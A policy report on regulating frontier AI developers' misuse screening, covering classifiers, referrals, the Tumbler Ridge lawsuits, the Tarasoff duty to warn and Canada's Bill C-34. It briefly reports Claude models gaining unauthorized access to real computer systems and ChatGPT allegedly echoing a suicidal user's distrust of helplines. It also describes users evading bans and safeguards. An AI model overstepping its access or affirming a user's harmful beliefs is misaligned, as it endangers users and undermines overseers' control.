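# Who should oversee misuse screening by frontier AI developers: the regulators and the legal categories

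## What misuse screening is and what a legal category decides

Misuse screening is how an AI developer detects users who seek harmful help from its models and decides what to do about them. The result may be a warning in a chat window, a closed account or, rarely, a report to the police. Screening matters most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have published fairly detailed accounts of their screening.

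Both companies largely decided for themselves how these systems would work. In February 2026, a ChatGPT user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months after OpenAI's leaders had decided not to report the account to police, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. There is no settled answer to which public body should oversee such decisions, and much depends on the kind of law that body would apply.

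### From usage policy to referral

Suppose a novelist who intends no harm is writing a thriller about an attack on a concert hall. Over two weeks, she asks a chatbot how security guards change shifts, how long police usually take to arrive and which doors a frightened crowd would run for.

Screening starts from a usage policy, the part of the developer's terms that sets out what users may not do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists threats, terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get around safeguards among uses the company may prohibit. OpenAI aims to allow factual, historical and educational questions about violence while leaving out operational instructions, so the novelist is probably within the rules.

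The developer may also check who the novelist is. A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is, and sometimes why they want the service, before or while the company serves them. OpenAI and Anthropic both use identity checks selectively. OpenAI occasionally asks for government-issued ID, according to its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes prompts that appear when a user opens certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. An individual then needs a physical photo ID and perhaps a live selfie; an organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. The novelist, on an ordinary chat plan, may never see such a prompt.

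Automated classifiers, programs that sort text or images by type of harm, do most of the detection. Anthropic uses versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations, and several can run on one conversation at once, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). OpenAI also uses blocklists, reports from other users, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. The novelist's questions might cause alarm only when two weeks of them are read together, and OpenAI has worked on recognizing warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. When a classifier flags a conversation or account, it marks it as possibly harmful.

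Human reviewers at OpenAI then assess the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. A reviewer will probably dismiss the flag if the novelist has pasted in draft chapters, but will have only her questions to judge by if she keeps her manuscript elsewhere.

Developers can take some actions without waiting for a reviewer. Anthropic can add instructions mid-conversation to steer the model's reply, or stop the reply altogether. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the response, and bans accounts only for egregious behavior. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Those totals include bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, so they are a poor guide to how many people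 sought dangerous help.

Very few cases end in a referral, in which the developer reports a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI's threshold is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The company applies it flexibly, because a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI told a Canadian minister that mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts had helped it refine the criteria. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), whereas Mint puts its earlier practice at roughly 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI published no baseline with the new number, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from a lower threshold and how much from better detection or more dangerous users. The first Community Safety Report is due in early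 2027, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

US law requires providers that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI sent the center 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic sent 15,079. For planned violence, by contrast, *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) found that US law let AI providers warn the authorities in an emergency but did not clearly require them to.

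The last step in screening is keeping a record. When a Claude user deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If an automated system has flagged the chat as a violation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic could therefore still have the novelist's questions about exits after the novelist deletes the chat.

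### When the developer cannot read the conversation

All of this assumes the novelist deals directly with the developer. She might instead use a writing app that a publisher built on the model through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call another's. The developer's customer is then the publisher, and Anthropic lets such customers decide whether to pass on identifiers for their individual users.

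Business customers have also pushed for more control over the data. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for organizations that had previously bought access with no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Many customers in regulated industries had difficulty with the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative in which the customer can store the logs, automated systems scan them, and flags go to the customer's own staff without needing review by Anthropic employees.

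OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar approach. Under it, the company receives a signal about the type and severity of a suspected risk and can act on it, but its staff don't see the customer's text, even after a flag. Images that may show child abuse are an exception because of the legal duty to report. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their own users' conduct and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires.

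A statute that requires "the developer" to review flagged conversations, or to report what they contain, may apply to a company that has deliberately arranged not to read them. If the statute instead applied to whoever holds the logs, it would cover banks, hospitals and publishers, which have far less experience judging AI misuse.

### Screening users, testing models and monitoring models

Public debate often confuses misuse screening with two other kinds of safety work. One is testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Anthropic, for instance, works with government bodies and private companies to measure whether a new model would give real help to someone attempting a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. These tests examine the model rather than customers' conduct. The other is monitoring a released model for harmful conduct that no user asked for. Banning a customer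 would not fix this, because the fault is in the model. Anthropic calls such conduct "autonomous misbehavior" to distinguish it from misuse, and OpenAI gives the example of a system that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

In practice the three overlap. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its tests of the model suggested that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so the company built new methods to screen users for misuse and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. Developers can also use the same stored logs to catch malicious customers and misbehaving agents.

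The distinction matters because several laws reach screening only through the other two activities. The main examples are frontier safety laws, which require frontier developers to produce safety plans, disclosures and incident reports. Under these laws, a developer may list screening as one safeguard among many in a published plan, or a regulator may learn of it after an incident. De Mello Barreto notes that an early California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The governor vetoed the bill. Most duties in frontier safety laws also depend on catastrophic risk, a statutory threshold of harm so large that even a genuine plan to attack one concert hall could fall below it.

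### What a legal category fixes

A legal category is what a law treats the developer or its service as, such as a product, a search engine, or a reporting institution. The choice of category settles six matters.

The legal category determines who is covered, and it may cover only part of a service. Anthropic publishes reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and other intermediaries, for only "certain features" of its chat service. The category determines what triggers a duty, such as an injury, a complaint or a suspicion. De Mello Barreto warns that if companies must report only the problems they discover, some may choose not to look. It also sets the standard of conduct, what the regulator may see, the remedy when something goes wrong, and which limits from privacy and speech law apply. In the United States, for example, a duty to report what a company finds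 is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than a duty to search.

The table applies these six matters to three categories in simplified form. Actual statutes vary, and some combine features of more than one column.

| | Product maker | Platform | Reporting institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that design or sell the product | Services that host, share or find content, often with extra duties above a size threshold | Types of firm on a statutory list, such as banks |
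| Trigger | An injury that the maker could have foreseen | Illegal or harmful content, a complaint, or a risk from the service as a whole | Suspicion about a customer, or a transaction above a set amount |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care, or a design without defects | Workable systems for assessing risk, moderating content and handling complaints | Identity checks, records and prompt reports |
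| What the authority sees | Evidence that the parties produce in court | Risk assessments, public reports and data it demands | The reports themselves, and the firm's records on inspection |
| Usual remedy | Damages for the injured person | Fines and orders to change the service | Penalties for the firm; possibly an investigation of the customer |
| Main legal limits | Proof of causation; protection of speech | Freedom of expression; data protection | Rules on government searches; secrecy of reports |

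Suppose a reviewer misreads the novelist's questions and treats her as a likely attacker. If the law treats the developer as a product maker, she will struggle to find a claim because she has suffered no physical injury. The developer has a reason to ban or report her, since the lawsuit it fears would come from the victims of an attack. Under a typical platform law, she could expect an explanation for the ban and a way to contest it. If the law treats the developer as a reporting institution, the reviewer's suspicion may be enough to require a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a US financial institution must file when it suspects a customer of crime. SARs are confidential, so the novelist might never learn that one was filed.

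If the novel is instead a cover story and the reviewer dismisses the flag, product law does not apply until someone is hurt, and then a court examines this one decision in detail. A platform regulator would more likely ask whether the review system works in general, and a single miss would not necessarily be a breach. For a reporting institution, failing to file a report can be a violation even if the attack never happens. That rule gives institutions a reason to report doubtful cases, most of which will look like the novelist's.

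Some people already propose the third model for AI. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, describes a version in which developers would verify users of high-risk capabilities, build risk profiles and send suspicious activity reports to law enforcement. It also notes the cost to businesses and the harm to privacy from linking verified identities to conversations that people may treat as therapy.

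### Who would supervise, and how to judge the result

A legislature can assign oversight to a new AI authority, a public body created for AI developers with its own staff, powers and statute. Or it can extend the remit of an existing regulator, such as a financial supervisor, an online-safety commissioner or a consumer-protection agency, to cover AI developers. Sometimes an existing agency argues, without a new statute, that the law it already enforces covers them. Some arrangements are hybrids, such as New York's frontier AI office, which sits inside a financial regulator.

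An existing regulator has investigators, established powers and case law. It would also apply its own legal category to misuse screening, with rules written for banks, websites or consumer goods. A new authority could work under rules that fit misuse screening, but it would have to hire people who understand the technology, then write and defend those rules while developers keep changing their systems.

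Three tests apply to either choice. Enforcement means a named body can discover when a developer has broken a duty and impose a consequence serious enough to change its conduct. A regulator that receives only what a company chooses to publish, such as a referral count without a baseline, does poorly on this test no matter how large a fine it can impose.

Delay includes both the time from a law's proposal to the day its duties bind and the time from a particular failure to a remedy. An old statute may have little delay of the first kind but a long delay of the second, because it already binds but enforcing it takes years of litigation.

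Accountability concerns who answers, and to whom, when a developer misses a dangerous user or when it bans or reports a harmless one. At present, a banned user's usual recourse is to appeal to the company that imposed the ban. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of the appeals. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 percent. The higher reversal rate could mean that the company made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. In both periods there was only about one appeal for every 28 bans, so the true rate of wrongful bans is unknown. Appeals can't reveal dangerous users whom a reviewer wrongly cleared, because those users have no reason to complain.

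## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits and the duty to warn

A lawsuit can expose cases in which a developer noticed a dangerous user and took no further action, a mistake that users' appeals never reveal. Tort law, the civil law under which injured people sue those they hold responsible, already applies to AI developers and needs no new agency. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may decide whether tort law gives developers a duty to warn, which would require them to alert a threatened person or the authorities about danger from someone else.

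### The shooting and the lawsuits

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, but did not tell the police. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), on February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

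OpenAI accepts much of what its critics say. It has admitted that the shooter's use of ChatGPT was concerning enough for a ban and that she got around the ban by opening a second account (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The company went to the police only after the shooting (Fortune, 2026). In April, chief executive Sam Altman apologized to the town's residents for not telling the police about the banned account (Gulf News, *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*).

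OpenAI says it saw no evidence of an imminent attack when it closed the account. According to Gulf News, it also says it would have reported the account under guidelines it adopted later. Under the procedure OpenAI described in April 2026, a case with signs of serious real-world harm gets a deeper investigation, and staff assess the risk against structured criteria before deciding on a referral. The company still looks for a risk that is both imminent and credible. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so a strict reading of "imminent" could exclude someone who plans slowly, even if the reviewer finds the plan fully credible.

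The first known claim came in March 2026, when the parents of a critically wounded girl sued in the British Columbia Supreme Court. On April 29, families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of providing a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT (Michigan Public, 2026). On September 2, people who were present at the shooting filed another 30 complaints (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September complaints because it walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

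The province announced in July that it was hiring lawyers, and on September 21 it filed its own suit jointly with the Tumbler Ridge school district. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, they accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", and say they are liable for a defective product.

No court has yet tested the most damaging allegations. The families' lawyers say OpenAI kept quiet because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". They also say that when OpenAI closes an account for dangerous behavior, it tells the user how to return, including how to get around a 30-day suspension. The September complaints accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety. Mint's report that employees had urged OpenAI's leaders to contact the police is consistent with that accusation, but the company has not admitted to putting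 its image first.

OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the families' cases so that courts in British Columbia can hear them. By early December 2026, no court was reported to have ruled on that request or on whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty to warn. The most recent decision, on December 3, concerned public access to the shooter's chat logs.

### Referrals before and after the attack

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter in its *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on October 30, 2026. At that pace, it would make over 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the 15 to 30 a year that Mint reports it made previously.

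According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the post does not break the number down by outcome or place and gives no way to verify it independently. The post links to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference. Two good outcomes are weak evidence about the other referrals, some of which may have concerned people as harmless as the novelist researching her thriller.

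The post also omits the number of accounts that OpenAI banned for violence, so outsiders can't work out how often such a ban now leads to a referral. The lawsuits concern OpenAI's decision about whether to refer a banned account. The promised Community Safety Report will cover the second half of 2026, so it may not show what the company did before the attack either.

Police are unlikely to fill this gap by requesting user data. Investigators can request a user's chats only once they have a reason to investigate that user, and before an attack the developer may be the only one aware of that reason. OpenAI reported 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026.

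### Tarasoff and the chatbot provider

American tort law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. Someone who overhears a threat in a bar, for example, generally has no legal duty to call the police. The law makes an exception for special relationships, such as the one between a jailer and a prisoner, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court extended that exception to therapists.

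In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her family sued, and the court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist with good reason to believe a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Those steps can include warning the victim or notifying the police. Most US states now recognize some version of the duty.

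*Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, by Drexel University law professor Anat Lior, argues for extending the duty to warn to AI companies. Lior reasons that these companies can learn of threats and act on them, because people tell chatbots about violent thoughts and mental health struggles, and most companies already have systems that flag worrying conversations. Therapists must also break strict confidentiality to warn anyone, while AI companies in the United States face much weaker privacy rules.

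Whether the analogy works depends on three elements of the *Tarasoff* duty.

**A special relationship.** A therapist knows the patient, has professional training and has agreed to provide care. A chatbot provider has a contract with the user and can close the account, but its staff may never have read anything the user wrote. On those facts, the relationship looks more like the one between a phone company and its callers.

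The comparison with a therapist becomes stronger once trained staff have examined a user's conversations and judged the user dangerous enough to ban. But the relationship arguably ends when the company closes the account, which is also when it knows the most about the user. That argument is harder to apply to Van Rootselaar because she had a second account. If OpenAI should have recognized her, it was still serving a user it had already judged dangerous.

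The plaintiffs can argue that they don't need to prove a special relationship. That requirement applies when a defendant is accused of failing to stop someone else, but a defendant that helped create the danger generally owes a duty of care without one. The product-defect claims matter partly because they concern what ChatGPT told the shooter, as well as what OpenAI's staff failed to tell the police.

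**An identifiable victim.** Poddar had told his therapist whom he meant to kill. Lior points out that violent talk with a chatbot is often diffuse, with no named target. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a youth in county custody had said that if released he would kill a young child in the neighborhood. The county released him, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. California's supreme court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child.

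A threat against "a school" may or may not be specific enough to meet the requirement of an identifiable victim. A school in a town as small as Tumbler Ridge is far easier to identify than a child in a large neighborhood, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that OpenAI had reason to connect the user's plans with that school. California's legislature kept the requirement in 1985, nine years after *Tarasoff*, when it limited therapists' liability for failing to warn to cases involving a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

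OpenAI's current criteria don't require a named target, so the company may be reporting cases in which a court would find no duty to warn. *Tarasoff* is also a California decision, so a court in British Columbia wouldn't have to follow it.

OpenAI can argue that the ban was a reasonable step given what it knew. The plaintiffs answer that a ban does not protect anyone offline. A ban can also fail online, as this one did. OpenAI now aims to ban a user's other accounts and detect attempts to open new ones, which a court could also treat as part of reasonable care.

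Referring a user to the police is not straightforward, because the company must identify the user, find the right police force (possibly abroad) and send enough of the conversation for officers to judge the threat. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist alerted the police, but this did not prevent the killing. A chatbot provider usually can't warn the potential victim instead, because it may not know who that is.

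Accuracy matters most to this last element. Lior notes that trained mental health professionals find violence hard to predict, and that a company's reviewers are not clinicians. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. Its screening as a whole catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly selects one in 100,000 harmless users. It would correctly report 45 people and wrongly report about 5,000, so fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real attacker. These numbers are invented, but they show how even very accurate screening can report mostly harmless people to police when real attackers are rare. They also make the alleged remark about "reporting thousands" sound less absurd, though it would hardly excuse failing to report a case that reviewers had singled out.

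Lior therefore proposes a narrow duty that would apply only after an automated system has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the flag. It could begin with the most serious and credible threats. Companies would not have to report every alarming sentence, and a court could ask whether the company knew that someone was in danger without first deciding whether a chatbot is a product, a service or a form of media.

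The human-review requirement can exclude even repeatedly flagged accounts from the duty, as another case in Lior's article shows. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself in October 2025 after forming what his father's lawsuit calls a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini chatbot. The suit says Google had flagged his account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Lior's duty would not have applied if no employee had looked at those flags. The case also involved danger to the user himself. A duty modeled on *Tarasoff*, which protects a patient's potential victims, would have to be extended to cover that danger.

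### What a court can see and order

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, can produce material that governments don't get by asking. OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history with British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province argues in court that the most important evidence is the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

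The review records may be more useful for oversight than the chats. Unlike a count of total referrals, they could show who examined the account, which criteria the reviewers used and why the company's leaders decided against a referral.

The December 3 decision shows that a court can also make evidence public. OpenAI and Altman wanted the chat logs kept secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that they had not given compelling reasons and ordered the logs released with narrow redactions, including of advice on making explosives or other weapons, according to CityNews. She declined to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that ChatGPT's responses to a user who had described herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the cases.

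Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that ChatGPT was covered by the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting the disclosure of users' electronic communications. She didn't hold that the act could never apply. If other courts go further and exclude chatbots from it, developers will have one less legal reason to withhold conversations, and users will lose a protection they may have assumed they had.

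The courts' second power is to award damages. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new secondary school, and the families seek compensation for deaths and injuries. The pressure this puts on OpenAI depends partly on where the cases are heard. A Canadian court would probably award substantially less than an American one, according to Gulf News. The Supreme Court of Canada, for example, has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978. Moving the cases, as OpenAI has requested, could therefore change how much it pays for a missed referral, even if judges in both countries would find it liable.

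A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. The province has asked for one to prevent a similar tragedy. An injunction could require OpenAI to refer certain banned users to the police, improve its detection of repeat accounts or let an independent monitor inspect its decisions. The parties could also agree to similar terms in a settlement, which a court could enforce.

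Such an order would bind only OpenAI, leaving its competitors free to use any threshold they liked. A judge would also have to write rules for a system that OpenAI changes constantly, and would probably need outside experts to check compliance. If the order specified a classifier or review procedure, it might soon be out of date. If it required only "reasonable" referrals, the parties could be back in court over what that meant.

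OpenAI has already changed its practices without being ordered to. It has made more referrals, and in October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations that show a fixation on violence and that the company might temporarily pause accounts after several such conversations. It is also restricting details about past mass attacks for all users, whatever their age or reason for asking. The lawsuits, public anger and pressure from politicians may all have contributed, but we can't tell from the timing alone which of them did.

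Under those changes, the novelist may lose access to ordinary historical information, and police may visit a harmless user's home. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits leave out the interests of both, since neither is a party and every plaintiff has reason to want more intervention.

### Proving that a warning would have worked

To prove negligence, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI failed to act with reasonable care and that the harm would probably not have happened if it had. In its complaint, the province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the shooting, which is easier to prove than that the call probably would have prevented it.

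Suppose there was a 70 percent chance that the police would have followed up on a referral in June 2025, a 70 percent chance that they would then have found grounds to do something effective, and a 70 percent chance that the effect would have lasted until February. The chance of preventing the attack would then be 34 percent, which is below the usual civil standard of more than 50 percent even though each step was likely. The real probabilities are unknown. The police might have removed weapons from the home, or they might have spoken to her once and closed the file.

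The evidence on this point is split between two countries. OpenAI says the police, mental health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The province says the company's records are in the United States. Both are probably right. It is easier to examine what OpenAI knew in a California court, and what local institutions would have done about it in a British Columbia one.

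The product claim depends instead on whether ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack. The plaintiffs would have to show that the answers made a difference to someone who might have attacked anyway, but they would not have to prove what the police would have done with a warning.

Litigation is slow. Eighteen months after OpenAI closed the account, and seven months after the first federal suits, the parties are still disputing which country's courts should hear the cases. A tort case can also begin only after someone has suffered harm. If OpenAI wrongly dismissed the risk from a hundred dangerous users and none of them attacked anyone, no one would have a reason to sue, so no judge would see the pattern.

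### Why liability may discourage looking

The complaints against OpenAI and Google both rely on the companies' own safety systems. A company that never flags a conversation creates no record that it knew of danger. Lior warns that a duty to act on worrying content could lead companies to monitor less, on the theory that they cannot be liable for what they do not know.

A duty to warn that depends on actual knowledge can discourage screening. A firm that screens carefully might find 1,000 alarming accounts and report 100 of them. If one of the other 900 users kills someone, the victim's family can ask why the firm didn't report that user. A second firm with the same kinds of users but no screening would not be liable under this duty. The first firm can reduce its risk by reporting all 1,000 accounts, which would harm many innocent users, or by screening less.

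A court could respond by holding firms responsible for what they should have known. That would remove much of the advantage of ignorance, but the court would have to decide how much screening a reasonable developer does, and the industry has no settled standard. It would also have to decide how to treat arrangements in which business customers hold the logs and the developer's staff can't read them. Those arrangements serve real privacy needs, and there is no evidence that developers adopted them to avoid liability, but they could still help developers avoid it.

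Product liability has the opposite effect, since a plaintiff can argue that a chatbot without adequate safeguards is defective whether or not anyone at the company read the conversations. US evidence law also makes it safer for companies to improve their safeguards, because federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use safety measures adopted after an injury to prove earlier negligence. This rule may not cover all of OpenAI's revised guidelines, because the company says only that it adopted them after June 2025, and some could predate the shooting.

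OpenAI so far seems to be reporting more rather than monitoring less. But it is one company under intense public scrutiny, and it has not disclosed how many conversations it screens or how many of its referrals were mistaken. A smaller developer without that scrutiny could still decide that it is safer not to screen. To prevent that, a legislature could require every covered company to screen or report before anyone is hurt. Canada's response, Bill C-34, and proposals for suspicion reports like those banks file would both work through statute.

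## Canada's Bill C-34 and online-safety regulators

Online-safety law makes the companies that run online services responsible for reducing harm to users, and usually has a regulator check that they comply. These duties apply before anyone is hurt, so the law could cover a careless developer whom nobody has yet had reason to sue. Canada's version is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which culture minister Marc Miller introduced on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It would cover social media, AI chatbots and some other online services, and create a regulator called the Digital Safety Commission.

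The bill is not yet law. In early December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments succeed. The loudest disputes are about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hate speech, rather than chatbots.

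### Which chatbots count

The first-reading text of *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines a "chatbot service" as an AI system that meets five conditions. The table shows how they apply to a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, a coding agent (a tool that writes and runs software on a programmer's instructions) and a model that a developer sells to other businesses through an API.

| The system... | Consumer chatbot | Coding agent | Model sold through an API |
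|---|---|---|---|
| communicates over the internet | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| is available on a website or app that the public in Canada can access | Yes | Yes, if anyone can sign up | Doubtful for the API alone; yes for a public app built on it |
| gives adaptive, human-like answers in a conversational format | Yes | Probably | Depends on the app |
| can simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user | Probably | Arguable | Depends on the app |
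| generates responses that nobody fully determined in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The relationship condition is the least certain, according to the law firm Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*. A system need only be "capable of" simulating a friendship, a romance or therapy, even if its maker did not design or advertise it for that purpose. ChatGPT and Claude probably qualify, because people can use them as confidants.

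Whether the law covers a coding agent is less clear. An agent that runs on a general model and will discuss a user's personal life arguably has the necessary capability, while one that its maker has restricted to code probably doesn't. The federal cabinet could also exempt systems that exclusively serve a listed purpose, but an agent that answers general questions might not qualify. Whether the law covers a tool that someone is using to write malware could therefore depend on whether the tool can also talk like a friend, which has little to do with the danger.

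When a chatbot uses a model through an API, the duties fall on whoever operates the chatbot service, which for the novelist's writing app is probably the publisher. Osler's view is that an assistant only an organization's own staff can use would likely fall outside the definition. Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had warned in May that "AI chatbot" was not an established regulatory category, and that a definition limited to consumer products would cover the services of immediate concern but not the models they run on.

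A chatbot service that meets the definition is *regulated* only if its number of users reaches a threshold that cabinet has yet to set, or if cabinet designates it despite its smaller size because it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. A frontier developer's own chatbot would almost certainly reach the threshold, though the publisher's app might never do so.

### Duties that mostly concern the chatbot's answers

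Operators of regulated chatbots would have a "duty to act responsibly". Part of it is to take adequate measures against the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content to a user. The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content:

- intimate images shared without consent
- child sexual abuse material
- content that induces a child to self-harm
- content used to bully a child
- content that foments hatred
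- content that incites violence
- terrorism or violent extremism content

The same list applies to social media, and it leaves out much of the misuse that AI developers screen for, including help with fraud and with hacking for money. Training someone to carry out an attack counts as terrorism content only if the attack has a political, religious or ideological purpose. A chatbot that gave the same instructions to a man with a private grudge might not breach this duty unless it also encouraged him. The novelist has some protection because the terrorism category excludes content with a legitimate purpose, including art.

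The operator must also reduce the risk of certain harmful behaviors by the chatbot itself. These include posing as a human or a licensed professional, encouraging suicide or violence, and using manipulative techniques to build an emotional attachment that may cut the user off from other people or from reality. The Commission could add other behaviors by regulation.

The crisis rule comes closest to misuse screening. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation. It must direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is currently open and where they can reach a person.

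Some safety advocates want chatbots to do more than interrupt a conversation. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, calls the bill an important first step if the government implements it well, but says chatbots should have to recognize signs of distress, point the user to help and then end the conversation, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. A lawsuit gives his view some support. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025, alleges that ChatGPT at first told Alice to seek help but later echoed her distrust of helplines, saying they could "feel downright dangerous". No court has tested the claim, but if it is accurate, a single referral to a crisis line did little good once the conversation resumed.

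Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told the same reporters that the federal government must also deal with chatbots' tendency to affirm whatever a user says, which can be dangerous for someone with delusions. The bill's rule on manipulation might cover the worst cases, but probably not ordinary flattery.

These duties could also make companies too cautious. Under the bill, social media operators need not adopt measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression, but the matching duty for chatbots has no such clause. The Commission must consider freedom of expression and privacy when it writes regulations and guidelines, but companies have no similar instruction when they decide how much to block. If a chatbot refused to discuss the novelist's concert hall at all, the bill would give her little basis to object.

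### A published threshold without a duty to report

Each operator would have to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version. The plan would have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the RCMP or another police force about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. It would also have to give the number of referrals, name each police agency and describe the circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances, and the operator could withhold trade secrets.

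This duty requires a company to disclose its threshold for contacting the police but lets the company choose that threshold. Suppose a developer's published rule is to contact the police only when a user names a victim and a date within the next seven days. If a user describes a detailed plan to attack a named school next month, the developer can close the account and tell no one without breaching the disclosure duty. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by reporting that it has none.

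If the bill had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to disclose the threshold it was using, but the disclosure duty would not have required the phone call to the RCMP that British Columbia's lawsuit depends on.

The bill does try to influence these decisions by requiring the Commission to issue guidelines on when operators "should" notify the RCMP, what information to send and how to send it. The guidelines would apply to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury. That threshold is lower than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent and credible risk, and would be better suited to someone who plans slowly. But operators would face no penalty for ignoring a guideline, because penalties apply only to breaches of the act, its regulations and the Commission's orders.

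The guidelines might have more force in court. A family suing for negligence could cite them as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, which would help give judges the standard they currently lack.

The Commission probably cannot make reporting to the police compulsory by itself. It may write regulations on how operators must "address" situations in which a user expresses an intention to kill, and one could argue that calling the police is a way of addressing them. But the bill also requires the minister to start a review of the law within three years of the review clause taking effect, and the review must include a recommendation on whether to oblige companies to notify the police. Parliament would be unlikely to ask for that recommendation if it had already given the Commission the power.

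The bill also does not require an operator "to proactively search content" on its service to identify harmful content, except that regulations may require technology that stops people from uploading child sexual abuse material. The crisis rule does require the system to recognize a dangerous statement when a user makes one. A chatbot already processes every message to answer it, so the company can meet that rule without having an employee read the chat or connecting one day's questions to those of the previous two weeks.

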